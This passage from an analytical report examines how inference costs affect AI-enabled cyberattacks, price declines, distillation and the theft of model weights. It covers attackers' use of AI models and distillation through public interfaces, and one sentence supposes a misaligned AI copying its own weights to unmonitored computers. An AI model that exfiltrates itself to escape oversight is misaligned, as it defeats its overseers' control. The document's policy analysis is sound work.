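Hong and colleagues also supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. Hands-on skill and materials therefore appear to limit biological attackers much more than the cost of inference does. That conclusion rests mainly on mid-2025 models, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as the worst that leading models could do. In *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, Ding and Anderson quote Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, as saying in November 2026 that models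 would soon be good enough at biology to make harm possible.

### Mass repetition

A shortage of skilled people used to be the main limit on the number of sophisticated cyberattacks. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* calls this "attacker scarcity". A software company with 50 employees may be safe from expert hackers even if its defences are poor, because the few people able to attack it have more valuable targets. If AI can do the difficult parts cheaply, smaller organisations become worth attacking too.

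Suppose an attempt costs c, succeeds with probability q and earns the attacker V if it succeeds. The attack is profitable on average when

q × V > c.

At $10 per attempt and a 1% chance of success, an attack is profitable if V, the value of a success, exceeds $1,000. An attacker who starts with $10,000 can then use the proceeds of the first thousand attempts to pay for the next thousand, so the initial budget matters less than it would for a spy or terrorist who makes no money from success. The attacker still needs enough chips, and people to do whatever the agents can't.

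*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) argues that cyberattacks can earn so much that heavy spending on inference may be worthwhile, and that an attacker can usually tell when an attempt has worked. In simple fraud, though, a longer chain of thought may add little to each message, so the attacker would do better to spend the money on more messages.

Publicly known attacks provide limited evidence about compute. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) reported malware in active use that relied on AI to change its behaviour while running. Three months later, SiliconANGLE's *Google warns attackers are wiring AI directly into live cyberattacks* (2026) reported that Google had found malware that sent requests to Gemini, Google's hosted model. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns,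 Google Finds* explains that some criminals were also selling AI tools that they described as independent models but that secretly relied on commercial services. One of these, Xanthorox, was advertised as self-hosted.

These cases show that attackers don't always need the weights. Google's reports probably understate the use of open models, though, because Google can monitor requests to Gemini but not a model running on someone else's server.

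By the middle of 2026, several reports had described hackers using DeepSeek's open-weight models. *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 2026) describes a Chinese-speaking hacker who used them to coordinate attacks on Asian organisations. Deccan Chronicle's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that groups linked to the Chinese state had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine work and to develop malware. In October, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. DeepSeek also sells access to its models through its own servers, so we can't tell from the model's name whether the hackers ran a private copy.

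Public reports of harmful use rarely include token counts or costs. In a discussion of hackers who misuse companies' own AI systems, CrowdStrike (2026) reported a campaign that sent nearly 200,000 requests to AI models in two minutes. If each request used 1,000 tokens, the campaign would have used 200 million tokens, which would cost $688. Processing them in two minutes would take about 3,000 accelerators. An attacker could not buy that many chips for $688, but a hosted service can supply them briefly, and the victim pays if the attacker uses a victim's account.

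Many of these attacks still depend on human skill. In June 2026, GuidePoint Security's *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* quoted Jason Baker, a consultant at the company, as saying that much of the AI-generated malware researchers had seen in real attacks wasn't very good. Experts can do much better with open models. Metz reports in *A hacking competition shows the power of China’s approach to AI* that the security company Tenzai used Z.ai's open models to win a three-month contest to find flaws in the live networks of banks, airlines and government agencies.

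The limit on mass repetition therefore depends on the kind of attack. Money may matter for crude fraud, where each attempt is easy and the attacker wants as many as possible. Model quality and skill matter more when every target has different defences. Some Chinese developers are now trying to limit the quality of the models available to attackers. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the attacking abilities of their newest models, while Alibaba released its latest flagship model without publishing the weights. Attackers can keep using older models, but future open models may not improve as quickly at cyberattacks.

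### Whether extra inference favours attackers

The cost of an attack also matters relative to the cost of defending against it. If extra inference helps attackers more than defenders, a small attacker could cause problems even for a much richer defender.

In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) tested this with 39 attack challenges and 31 defence questions. In the attack challenges, an agent had to break into a test system or solve a similar problem to find a hidden piece of text. In the defence questions, it had to search security records to work out what happened in a past attack. Most attempts had a spending limit of $2.10. The researchers then checked how many successes would have remained under a limit of $0.80. The table shows the share of challenges solved or points earned.

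| Model | Attack, $0.80 limit | Attack, full limit | Defence, $0.80 limit | Defence, full limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 91.3% | 93.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 74.1% | 81.0% |

Kassianik and colleagues conclude that a larger inference budget helps attackers more reliably than defenders. On defence, agents often used the extra budget for further searches after they had missed an important piece of evidence. But GPT-5.5 gained more on defence than on attack. Limited room for improvement also explains why Opus 4.8 gained little on defence and GPT-5.5 gained little on attack.

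The clearest support comes from DeepSeek V4 Flash, which had room to improve on both. When the researchers doubled its defence limit to $4.20, its score rose by only 0.9 percentage points, well within the margin of error. One cheap model isn't much evidence for a general rule about attackers and defenders.

The defence questions were also public and dated from 2017. Without access to the records, Opus 4.8 still earned half the points and GPT-5.5 earned 54.9%, which suggests that the models had learned some answers in training. The test covered investigations after an attack, whereas a defender who looks for flaws before an attacker finds them does much the same work as the attacker and may benefit just as much from extra inference. Because the spending limits were only a few dollars, the results don't show what either side could gain by spending thousands.

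Other tests were more favourable to defenders. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) studied contests in which AI agents simultaneously attacked and defended live systems. Multi-stage attacks often didn't finish within the 15 minutes allowed, while defending agents often found and blocked weaknesses sooner, although their fixes sometimes interrupted the service. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), a small model that an organisation could run on its own computers detected attacks by a frontier model faster than a frontier defender did. The quality of the defender's actions mattered more than having an agent present.

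Permission to use a model can matter more to attackers and defenders than a few dollars of inference. In the attack challenges, Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 and solved 9.4% of the challenges. After OpenAI verified the researchers' account, Sol solved 87.2%, though other changes to the service may have contributed. DeepSeek V4 Flash never refused, and each challenge it solved cost $1.45 on average. Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) argues that such restrictions help attackers by hindering security research. When closed models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack on its systems, the company used GLM-5.2 instead.

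Defenders also have to pay for protection when no one is attacking. TechTrenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* contrasts the $0.28 cost of an attack task on DeepSeek V4-Pro with about $35,000 a year for one unit of continuous AI protection from Microsoft. The article acknowledges that the two prices measure different things. Still, an attacker can choose when to spend money and may need only one successful run, while a defender has to keep its AI systems running between attacks to stay safe.

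A small organisation may not be able to afford this alone. Microsoft includes some of the protection at no extra charge in its most expensive business subscriptions, which spreads the cost over many customers. A company with many chips can watch thousands of networks and use what it learns from an attack on one to protect the others. Inference scaling can favour compute holders in this case, even though the attack is cheap.

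## How fast the price of a given capability falls, and what distillation adds

A task that only a large company can afford this year may be cheap in two years. If so, a compute holder's advantage on that task is temporary, and a small actor can wait. How long it must wait depends on how quickly prices fall and on whether developers can build the results of expensive reasoning into the weights of cheaper models.

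### What Ord and Epoch AI disagree about

In October 2025, Ord used a chart OpenAI had published for o1 to compare the gains from more inference and more reinforcement learning. Using 100 times as much inference raised o1's score on AIME from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, a developer would need 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match what a user gets from 100 times as much inference.

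Developers could afford increases of that size at first because reinforcement learning started as a tiny part of training. Ord estimates that it added about 1% to the cost of training the first reasoning models, while their longer chains of thought made each use about 30 times as expensive. By July 2025, xAI seemed to have used as much computation on reinforcement learning for its model Grok 4 as on pre-training. From there, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total cost of training by 5.5 and helps about as much as tripling inference. Ord therefore expects most further gains to come from longer reasoning, which adds to the cost of every use.

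Two months later, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord worked out what agents cost per hour of human work. He took the cost of a task from a METR chart and divided it by the time the task takes a person. At their most efficient point, the models cost from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for o3. But costs rose steeply near the limit of what a model could do. On the longest tasks that o3 could complete with a 50% success rate, it cost $350 an hour, compared with $120 for a human engineer. Ord warned that METR had only estimated the prices of OpenAI's models, and that the true costs might be several times lower. If the pattern holds, though, users will have to wait for each new capability to become affordable.

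Epoch AI accepted in its February 2026 reply that harder tasks need longer outputs and that users pay for them every time. But all the models in Ord's cost comparison were among the best available when they came out, so the comparison can't show what the same result costs a year or two later. Epoch AI expects that cost to fall because smaller models catch up with older, larger ones, better software reduces the computation per token, models learn to reach an answer in fewer tokens, and chips get cheaper.

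Its main example is FrontierMath. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of the problems. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold over those eight months. At that rate, it would fall about 5.2-fold in a year. This is at the low end of Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of a given capability falls "very roughly" 5- to 10-fold a year.

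Epoch AI also doubts the figure of 10,000. Ord had to read the slopes off a few points on a chart with no numbers on one axis. In a separate study at a much smaller scale, one method of reinforcement learning improved results more than twice as steeply as another. If developers have found better methods since o1, more of the improvement may come from training and less from inference that users have to buy.

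Ord mostly describes the cost of the best result available at a given time, while Epoch AI describes how the cost of one fixed result changes over time, so both can be right. A company that always wants the best answer will keep paying for long reasoning, but someone who needs a particular capability and has no deadline can wait until it is cheap.

### How fast prices have fallen

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured both trends. They combined Epoch AI's test results with archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025 to calculate the cost of running each model on three benchmarks. They then kept only the models that improved on all earlier ones in either score or price, since a careful buyer would choose among those. The table shows how many times cheaper a given score became each year, with the 90% confidence interval in brackets.

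| Benchmark | All models | Open-weight models only |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 5.3 (2.4 to 11.5) | 4.6 (2.2 to 9.6) |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7 (5.3 to 25.9) | 4.7 (1.9 to 11.3) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 4.7 (0.7 to 32.2) | too little data |

The software result comes from only 13 price points and is consistent with no fall. The open-weight results are better evidence about small actors. A developer can cut the price of a closed model by accepting a smaller profit, but competition between hosts keeps the price of an open model close to its running cost. The fivefold yearly fall for open models is therefore more likely to reflect lower running costs. After allowing for cheaper chips, Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a threefold yearly fall to better algorithms, a category that includes distillation.

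Prices fell fastest at the highest levels of performance. On GPQA Diamond, the price of a given score fell 31-fold a year among the highest-scoring models and 1.7-fold among the lowest-scoring. This supports Epoch AI's argument, since small actors are most likely to need price cuts on new and difficult capabilities.

But the same data also support Ord. The cost of running whichever model held the record rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, depending on the benchmark. This estimate is rough because only five to seven models set records on each benchmark. Gundlach and colleagues explain how the cost of the record can rise while prices fall. If inference becomes 10 times cheaper but the next improvement needs 100 times as much of it, the new record costs 10 times as much as the last one. They warn that access to the best results may become concentrated among people with large budgets.

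How much a buyer with a fixed budget gained over time depended on the test. On GPQA Diamond, scores levelled off among models below a given price, and roughly half of the overall progress coincided with higher spending. On the mathematics test, models that cost $0.10 to run scored about as well as $1 models had three months earlier.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a much slower fall. Zhu combined 21,024 posted prices with a capability score for each model, estimated from many benchmarks. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token at a given level of capability fell by about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold (95% interval 10% to 59%).

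Nearly all of this fall came from developers releasing better models at similar prices. The prices of existing models fell by only 7% a year. Half of the total fall occurred in two months, February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered Zhu's data. His index didn't fall from January to July 2026, although the data are too noisy to rule out a modest decline.

At the other extreme, Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the price of a given capability falls by a factor of 13 each year. According to Zhu, the underlying study by Emberson and Roodman covers the period since 2023 and tracks the cheapest way to reach each level of performance, whatever the model, reasoning setting or token budget.

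### Why prices per token and per task disagree

The cost of a task is the number of tokens it uses multiplied by the average price per token. In the FrontierMath example, the number of tokens fell 8.6-fold but the cost fell only threefold, so the average price per token must have risen nearly threefold. Someone who looked only at token prices would think the work had become more expensive.

A reasoning model may have a lower price per token than an older model and still cost more per answer because it generates more tokens. For this reason, Gundlach and colleagues priced whole benchmark runs. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reported that the price per token for equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. In its reply to Ord, Epoch AI called its earlier work on token prices poor evidence for this question because that work didn't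 account for reasoning models.

Different kinds of token also have different prices. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down the spending of coding agents at Kimi K3's list prices. With low reasoning effort, output made up 3.6% of the tokens and 53.6% of the bill. Repeated text, which the server had already processed, made up 89.9% of the tokens and 26.8% of the bill. Zhu's index assumes three input tokens for every output token and leaves out discounts for repeated text. A company could make agents cheaper by lowering its price for repeated text without changing the index.

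The studies also differ in which models they count. Zhu averages over all the models on sale, including many that a buyer looking for a low price wouldn't choose. Emberson and Roodman assume a buyer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model, which can save a lot of money. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), the same data-analysis tasks cost an average of $8.46 each with GPT-6 Astra and at most $0.055 with a GLM model, a difference of more than 150 times. Users save this money only if they find the cheaper model's answers good enough.

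When Zhu tracked only the cheapest model above a high level of capability, the price per token fell 2.3-fold a year, still well below 13-fold. He also tried to measure prices per task, but couldn't tell whether they had risen or fallen because he had only one set of token counts, from the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to earlier months. His data covered 14 of the 87 models that Emberson and Roodman had identified as the cheapest at some level of capability, too few to test the 13-fold estimate.

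For a small actor who needs a specific task done and can change models, the cost per task matters more than the average price of a token. The estimates of 5-fold or more are therefore more relevant. But they rely on benchmarks, and developers may have trained their models on the same or similar questions. When Zhu removed six benchmarks that showed signs of this, his main estimate of the yearly fall dropped from 40% to 29%. Unusual tasks, including many harmful ones, may become cheaper more slowly than the benchmarks suggest.

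### How long a small actor has to wait

A simple formula shows when money causes the delay and when access to a good enough model does. It is only an illustration. Suppose a task costs C with the best model today, a small actor can spend B on it, and the price falls by a factor of f each year. After t months, the task costs C / f^(t/12). Setting this equal to B and solving for t gives the time until the actor can afford it. The actor also has to wait L months for an open-weight model that can do the task. The total wait in months is the longer of

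L and 12 × log(C/B) / log(f).

Epoch AI gives the example of an AI that can copy the web interface of a complex economic model for $50,000. If the price falls tenfold a year, an actor with $500 has to wait two years to afford it. Open-weight models were only four to seven months behind on AISI's cyber tests. If the lag were similar for this task, a capable open-weight model would be available well before the actor could afford to run it.

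A full run of AISI's simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Claude Opus. An actor with $500 could afford that immediately and would only have to wait for a good enough open-weight model, so faster price cuts wouldn't shorten the wait.

The next table gives the wait for the money alone, at four of the rates above.

| Cost of the task compared with the budget | 1.7-fold yearly fall | 5-fold | 10-fold | 13-fold |
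|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the budget | none | none | none | none |
| 10 times the budget | 52 months | 17 months | 12 months | 11 months |
| 100 times the budget | 104 months | 34 months | 24 months | 22 months |
| 1,000 times the budget | 156 months | 52 months | 36 months | 32 months |

If the price falls tenfold a year, it falls by a factor of about two to four during a lag of four to seven months. Money therefore becomes the limit once the task costs more than about two to four times the budget for it. That budget depends on how many tasks the actor has. Someone with $100,000 and 200 tasks can spend $500 on each, so they would wait two years for the price of the $50,000 task to fall that far. If they needed it done only once, they could pay for it now.

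The wait also depends on how fast the initial cost of new capabilities rises. If that cost rises threefold from one year to the next, and the cost of each capability then falls tenfold a year, each year's new capabilities take about six months longer to reach an actor with a fixed budget than the previous year's. If the initial cost rises 18-fold a year, they take 15 months longer. Such an actor can therefore get every capability eventually and still fall further behind the companies that can pay for new ones immediately.

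The formula assumes that the actor keeps switching to better and cheaper models. Zhu found that the posted prices of existing models fell by only 7% a year, and at that rate a 100-fold fall would take more than 60 years. People who run their own copy of an old model benefit from cheaper chips and better serving software, but not from the savings that come with new weights. A small actor whose budget is far below the cost therefore needs someone to keep publishing new models.

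### How distillation puts reasoning into the weights

Distillation is one of the ways developers make those new models cheaper. A developer has a strong model reason at length about many problems, often several times on each. The developer then checks the answers, for example by running the code or comparing a number with the known solution, and discards the attempts that failed. The remaining text is used to train a cheaper model, adjusting its weights until it tends to produce similar reasoning and answers.

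A distilled model can save money in two ways. If it has fewer parameters, each token costs less. If the developer trains it on short solutions, or only on final answers, it also uses fewer tokens. The strong model may have tried ten approaches before finding one that worked, while the distilled model can learn to start with the successful one.

DeepSeek made distillation widely known in January 2025. Alongside its reasoning model R1, it published six smaller models, which it made by training versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama on about 800,000 examples produced with R1. They ranged from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, compared with 671 billion for R1. Anyone could download them and get some of R1's reasoning ability without the hardware needed to run R1.

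Since then, several developers have reduced the number of tokens their models need. In Ord's comparison, o3 needed about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to get the same scores on SWE-bench and GPQA Diamond. Ord treats this as a small return on much more training, but someone who only wants o3's scores can get them with about a third of the tokens. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic also made Claude's reasoning much shorter between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.

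Newer models don't always use fewer tokens. Ord noticed that on METR's tasks, the older o1 did better than o3 or GPT-5 when all three had small token budgets. In the 2026 tests by McFadyen and colleagues, newer models used fewer tokens on only four of six benchmarks. These comparisons can't separate the effect of distillation from that of other improvements in training.

Epoch AI mentions two limits on distillation. Below some number of parameters, a model may be too small to work well as a general agent, however good its training data. Heavily distilled models also seem more brittle, and benchmarks may overstate how well they do on less familiar tasks.

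### Who pays for the reasoning data

Somebody has to buy the long reasoning before a cheaper model can learn from it. If a developer wants K checked examples, each attempt costs c, and a fraction q of attempts succeeds, the data cost

K × c / q.

Suppose the developer wants 100,000 examples and pays $3.44 per million tokens. If each attempt uses 10,000 tokens and half succeed, the data cost about $6,900, which a small actor could afford. If each attempt uses 100 million tokens and 30% succeed, the data cost $115 million, excluding training.

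Distillation is worth the investment only for someone with enough tasks. If it saves $300 on a task that used to cost $344, the second dataset pays for itself after about 380,000 tasks. A company with a million tasks would gain, while a small actor with 290 would spend less by paying for each one directly. Distilling the most expensive reasoning therefore makes financial sense only for compute holders.

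Once the model is distilled, however, the benefits are in its weights, which others can copy. If the company publishes them, a small actor can do for $44 what used to cost $344, without contributing to the $115 million. This reverses part of Ord's argument about theft and open weights, because when a developer runs the inference during training instead of leaving it to users, anyone who copies the model gets some of what the developer paid for.

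### AlphaGo Zero with and without search

Developers can also repeat the process. They give a model extra inference to improve its answers, train a new model to produce those better answers directly, and then give the new model extra inference too. Researchers call this iterated distillation and amplification. Ord explains it using AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go.

AlphaGo Zero started with an untrained network. For any position, the network estimated which moves were promising and who was likely to win. To choose a move, a search algorithm ran the network thousands of times to explore possible continuations. This amplification step made the program play much better than the network could alone.

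After the program had played 25,000 games against itself, DeepMind distilled the results of its search by training the network to predict the moves the search had chosen and the winner of each game. It could then make some of the better choices without searching, so the next round of search started with a stronger network. Within 72 hours, the program could beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the world champion Lee Sedol, by 100 games to zero. It stopped improving after 40 days and 29 million games.

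With search, the final version of AlphaGo Zero had an estimated Elo rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee and the low 3,000s for the best human players. Its network alone, without search, was rated 3,055, which is still professional level. Someone with a copy of the network could therefore play at that level with very little computation per move.

But search still added 2,130 Elo points. Under the usual Elo formula, a player rated that far below an opponent would win about one game in 200,000. Distillation gave the network much of what earlier searches had found, and the improved network made further search more powerful. If language models behaved the same way, small actors would get very good models, but compute holders would keep a large advantage in direct competition.

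It isn't clear that they would. Go has fixed rules and a definite winner, so the result of each game showed which side had played better. For much of the work people want from language models, nobody can check the answers as reliably. Ord notes that the process might also stop producing improvements early, need a larger model at every step, or take years of engineering. As of October 2025, he knew of no lab that had made it work for language models, though he thought it might succeed in some subjects, such as mathematics and programming.

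If it did work, outsiders might not know, because a company could run many rounds privately and greatly improve its best model before releasing anything. The unreleased weights would then be more valuable to a thief than Ord's scenario of inference at deployment implies.

### Testing a model accused of distillation

A developer can also distil a competitor's model, without its weights or the competitor's consent, by sending it questions through its public interface and training on the answers. At $50 per million output tokens, the highest list price in *Same Context, Different Agents*, a billion tokens of answers would cost $50,000. That is a small sum for an AI company, and it includes none of the cost of training the competitor's model.

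In 2026, Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The article gives no evidence for the accusation and no reply from Moonshot. The timing casts some doubt on the accusation. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 from 12 June until 1 July, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, so Moonshot would have needed to collect most of the data before the shutdown or work very quickly once it ended.

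Whatever its training data, Kimi K3 shows how well one of the strongest open-weight models handles very hard tasks. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint evaluation by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3's cyber skills in July. The researchers switched off the closed American models' external safeguards so that refusals wouldn't hide what the models could do.

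ExploitBench, the first test, has 41 tasks based on real flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack, and it earns credit for reaching intermediate stages. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2 with 24%, but the leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder. The gap was widest at the highest stage, where an attacker can run any code on the target. The American models reached this stage on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 never reached it.

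On *The Last Ones*, the simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of 10 attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens. The two best closed models completed it in six and seven attempts out of 10.

Extra inference could make up for much of the second gap. If attempts are independent and these rates are accurate, the best closed model needs two attempts for about a 90% chance of at least one success, and Kimi K3 needs 22. At $344 per attempt, 22 attempts cost about $7,600, which a small actor can afford. But ten attempts are too few to measure a 10% success rate precisely, and the simulation has no defenders who might notice repeated failures. We don't have a success rate for the highest stage of ExploitBench, so there is no reason to expect that repeated attempts would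 be enough there.

The Decoder suggests distillation could explain why a model with strong general scores did badly at advanced attacks. Anthropic's filters block requests for such attacks, so the answers a competitor could collect from Claude would cover programming and general knowledge but very little of this skill. A model distilled from those answers would have the same gap.

The evaluation doesn't test this explanation, and others fit the results equally well. Moonshot may have had less compute or put less effort into cyber training. GLM-5.2 also failed to reach the highest stage on any task, which could mean that its developer distilled a filtered model too, or that both companies were behind. Kimi K3's overall cyber score came from a single benchmark, and the researchers called their results preliminary. The gap may not last long, since Anthropic later found that GLM-5.3 was almost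 as good as its Mythos at writing working attacks against known types of flaw.

If The Decoder is right, a developer's filters can keep some dangerous skills out of models that others distil from its model's answers. The filters would not stop a thief who copied the weights from using those skills, because the filters run on the developer's servers and the copied weights would still contain the skills.

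## What stolen weights are worth to a state and to a small group

Someone who copies a closed model's weights avoids the cost of training and the developer's rules, but still needs chips to run the model, and how many depends on the purpose. A group that wants one dangerous answer can use a single server, while a government that wants AI agents to do much of its intelligence services' work needs a large data centre.

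### What a thief could want

In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a quick list of possible motives, Dave Banerjee argues that a state such as Russia couldn't make money by selling access to a stolen model, because it has too few chips to serve the model as cheaply as OpenAI does. It might find customers for a model the developer hadn't released yet, but Banerjee expects the developer would then release its best model and win them back. Selling access would also expose the theft, because a developer can train a model to react to a secret passphrase and then try the phrase on the suspected copy.

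Current prices mostly support him. A thief who rents chips would pay about $344 for a task of 100 million tokens. A simulated cyberattack of that length costs about $85 at Anthropic's prices for Claude Opus. A thief who owns the chips could do the task for about $61, using SemiAnalysis's estimate of $1.22 per chip-hour. That would undercut Anthropic's price if Opus costs about as much to run as the trillion-parameter example, but Anthropic could cut its price. His argument therefore holds better for thieves who rent chips than for a state with its own data centres.

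The table compares other aims, using the earlier estimate of 50 accelerator-hours per 100-million-token task.

| Aim | Computation needed | Who has enough |
|---|---|---|
| Do a few tasks without safeguards | One server for days | Small groups and any state |
| Test the model's abilities and weaknesses | One server for a week or two | Small groups and any state |
| Train a cheaper model on its answers | From one server for days to 100,000 accelerators for a week, plus training | Depends on how long the answers take |
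| Do a million tasks a month | About 69,000 accelerators | Large states, hyperscalers and leading AI companies |
| Speed up AI research | Many accelerators for agents and experiments | States and AI developers |
| Publish or sell the weights | None | Anyone |

Banerjee expects some thieves to retrain a model until it no longer refuses harmful requests. He gives mass surveillance and bioterrorism as examples, although surveillance needs far more computation than bioterrorism.

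A government might also steal a rival's model weights to find out what the model can do. Lohn (2026) told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission in April that China had limited reasons to steal AI until recently. He thought this was changing because the leading models had begun to offer an advantage in cybersecurity. Anthropic hadn't made Mythos publicly available, so China could test it only by stealing it. A basic test doesn't take much computation. In about nine days, one server could run all 70 of AISI's narrow cyber tasks once each, with up to 50 million tokens per task.

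The compute needed to distill a stolen model depends on the examples the thief wants. Collecting 100,000 short examples, with 10,000 tokens per attempt and half the attempts successful, would take one server about five days. If each attempt used 100 million tokens and 30% succeeded, collecting the same number would take one server more than two centuries, 1,000 accelerators almost two years and 100,000 accelerators a week.

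Companies can also distil a model through its public interface, without stealing its weights. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that the American developer's chips then generate the training data, which frees Chinese developers' scarce chips for other work. Three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

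Stolen weights would also let a thief read the model's full reasoning, which OpenAI shows its customers only in summary. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained one version of a student model on a stronger model's exact reasoning and another on the summaries. The version trained on the exact reasoning usually did better after the initial training. After further training, it stayed ahead only with the largest amount of computation tested, and did worse than the other version with less. A thief with few chips might therefore gain little from the hidden reasoning.

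Banerjee sees more value in stealing a model that its developer uses internally but hasn't released. If such a model made AI research five times as fast, a country that was behind could use it to catch up or take the lead. The country would need chips to run the AI researchers and their experiments.

A thief could reduce a rival's lead by publishing its weights, without running the model. Banerjee thinks activists might do this on principle, but a state would worry about the diplomatic consequences. He also suggests that another government might pay more than $100 million for stolen weights, although he doubts they would be worth that much if open-weight models were only a couple of months behind. The thief could also be a misaligned AI that copies its own weights to unmonitored computers, where it would also need chips to run.

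### Four tasks a day or 48,000

Suppose three thieves steal the same model. One is a small group with a single server of eight accelerators, another is a company with 1,000 accelerators, and the third is a state with 100,000. The number of tasks each can do in a day is

number of accelerators × 24 hours ÷ accelerator-hours per task.

| Thief | Accelerators | Accelerator-hours per day | 100-million-token tasks per day |
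|---|---|---|---|
| Small group | 8 | 192 | about 4 |
| Company | 1,000 | 24,000 | 480 |
| State | 100,000 | 2.4 million | 48,000 |

The 50 accelerator-hour figure is the earlier estimate for a trillion-parameter model with 50 billion active parameters, based on SemiAnalysis's measurement of 821 tokens a second per H200. It assumes four-bit weights, chips running all day with full batches, and no reuse of text between requests.

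Other reasonable assumptions change the results by a factor of about two. Storing each weight in a full byte could reduce them to about two, 230 and 23,000 tasks a day. Using a model as small as Kimi K2.6 would raise them to about six, 710 and 71,000. A much larger model might not fit on the small group's server.

The small group can do four tasks a day only if it has several to run at once. If it has one task that is a single chain of steps, the server takes about 34 hours to finish it. The company and the state don't finish such a task any sooner on the same kind of chip, but they can work on many others at the same time.

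In AISI's simulated network attack, an attempt limited to 100 million tokens covers work that would take an expert about 20 hours. If every attempt succeeded, the small group's server would do the daily work of about 10 experts, the company's chips the work of 1,200, and the state's chips the work of 120,000. At the best closed models' success rates of 60% to 70%, these numbers would be about a third lower. Even so, a group that previously had no experts would gain the equivalent of a small team, which might be enough for one operation.

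### What the weights leave out

To run a stolen model, a thief needs computing power and knowledge of the model's architecture. The structure of the weights may reveal the architecture, according to *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024). A thief who has both can run the model, though probably not as well as the developer does.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), examines the knowledge that a thief mostly doesn't get by copying the weights. It includes faster ways to serve a model, the software that turns it into an agent, and the methods used to train it. The throughput in the calculation above comes from software tuned for a published model. If a thief's software ran an unfamiliar model at a quarter of that speed, the small group could do only one task a day and the state 12,000.

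Lacking the developer's agent software may matter less. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that methods such as better prompts, fine-tuning and agent software are relatively cheap to apply and could let even small teams get more from public models. These methods should also work on a stolen model, though a small team might not match the developer's tools.

Stolen weights provide a working model immediately, while a better training method can improve every model its new owner builds, provided the owner has enough chips, data and engineers to use it. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computation needed to train a language model to a given standard about every eight months. A state that trains its own models might therefore prefer the methods to the weights, whereas a small group can use only the weights.

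A stolen model also receives no further updates. When the developer releases a better one, the thief has to improve the old copy or steal again. Banerjee says developers would probably tighten security after a theft, so a thief might get only one chance. But Banerjee wouldn't be surprised if thieves got many chances.

### How quickly the advantage fades

Chinese companies publish the weights of most of their best models. Across dozens of tests, these models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. If that lag holds, a thief who steals a leading American model on its release date has about six and a half months before anyone can download something similar. A theft three months before release extends this to about nine and a half months, and one three months after release cuts it to about three and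 a half.

In six and a half months, the small group could do about 760 tasks, the company 95,000 and the state 9.5 million. That a period of exclusive use is short therefore matters little to a small group planning one operation. A state has more to lose from delay, since moving a large part of its work to a new model could easily take months.

When an open model catches up with a stolen one, the stolen model remains as dangerous as before, but the theft no longer gives the thief anything that others can't get by downloading the open model. The value of the training the thief avoided is a poor measure of this lost advantage. Ord estimates that this value falls fourfold a year, so $1 billion of training would still be worth about $470 million after six and a half months, even if an equally good model was by then available for free.

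An average lag can also hide large differences between skills. Kimi K3, for example, failed to reach the highest stage of ExploitBench, and some Chinese developers have since deliberately weakened their newest models' hacking abilities. A stolen model could keep its advantage longest in such dangerous skills, where developers hold back what they publish. But the software flaws a stolen model finds lose their value once defenders fix them, and the model's developer can use its own copy to help fix them.

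### Who could steal a leading model

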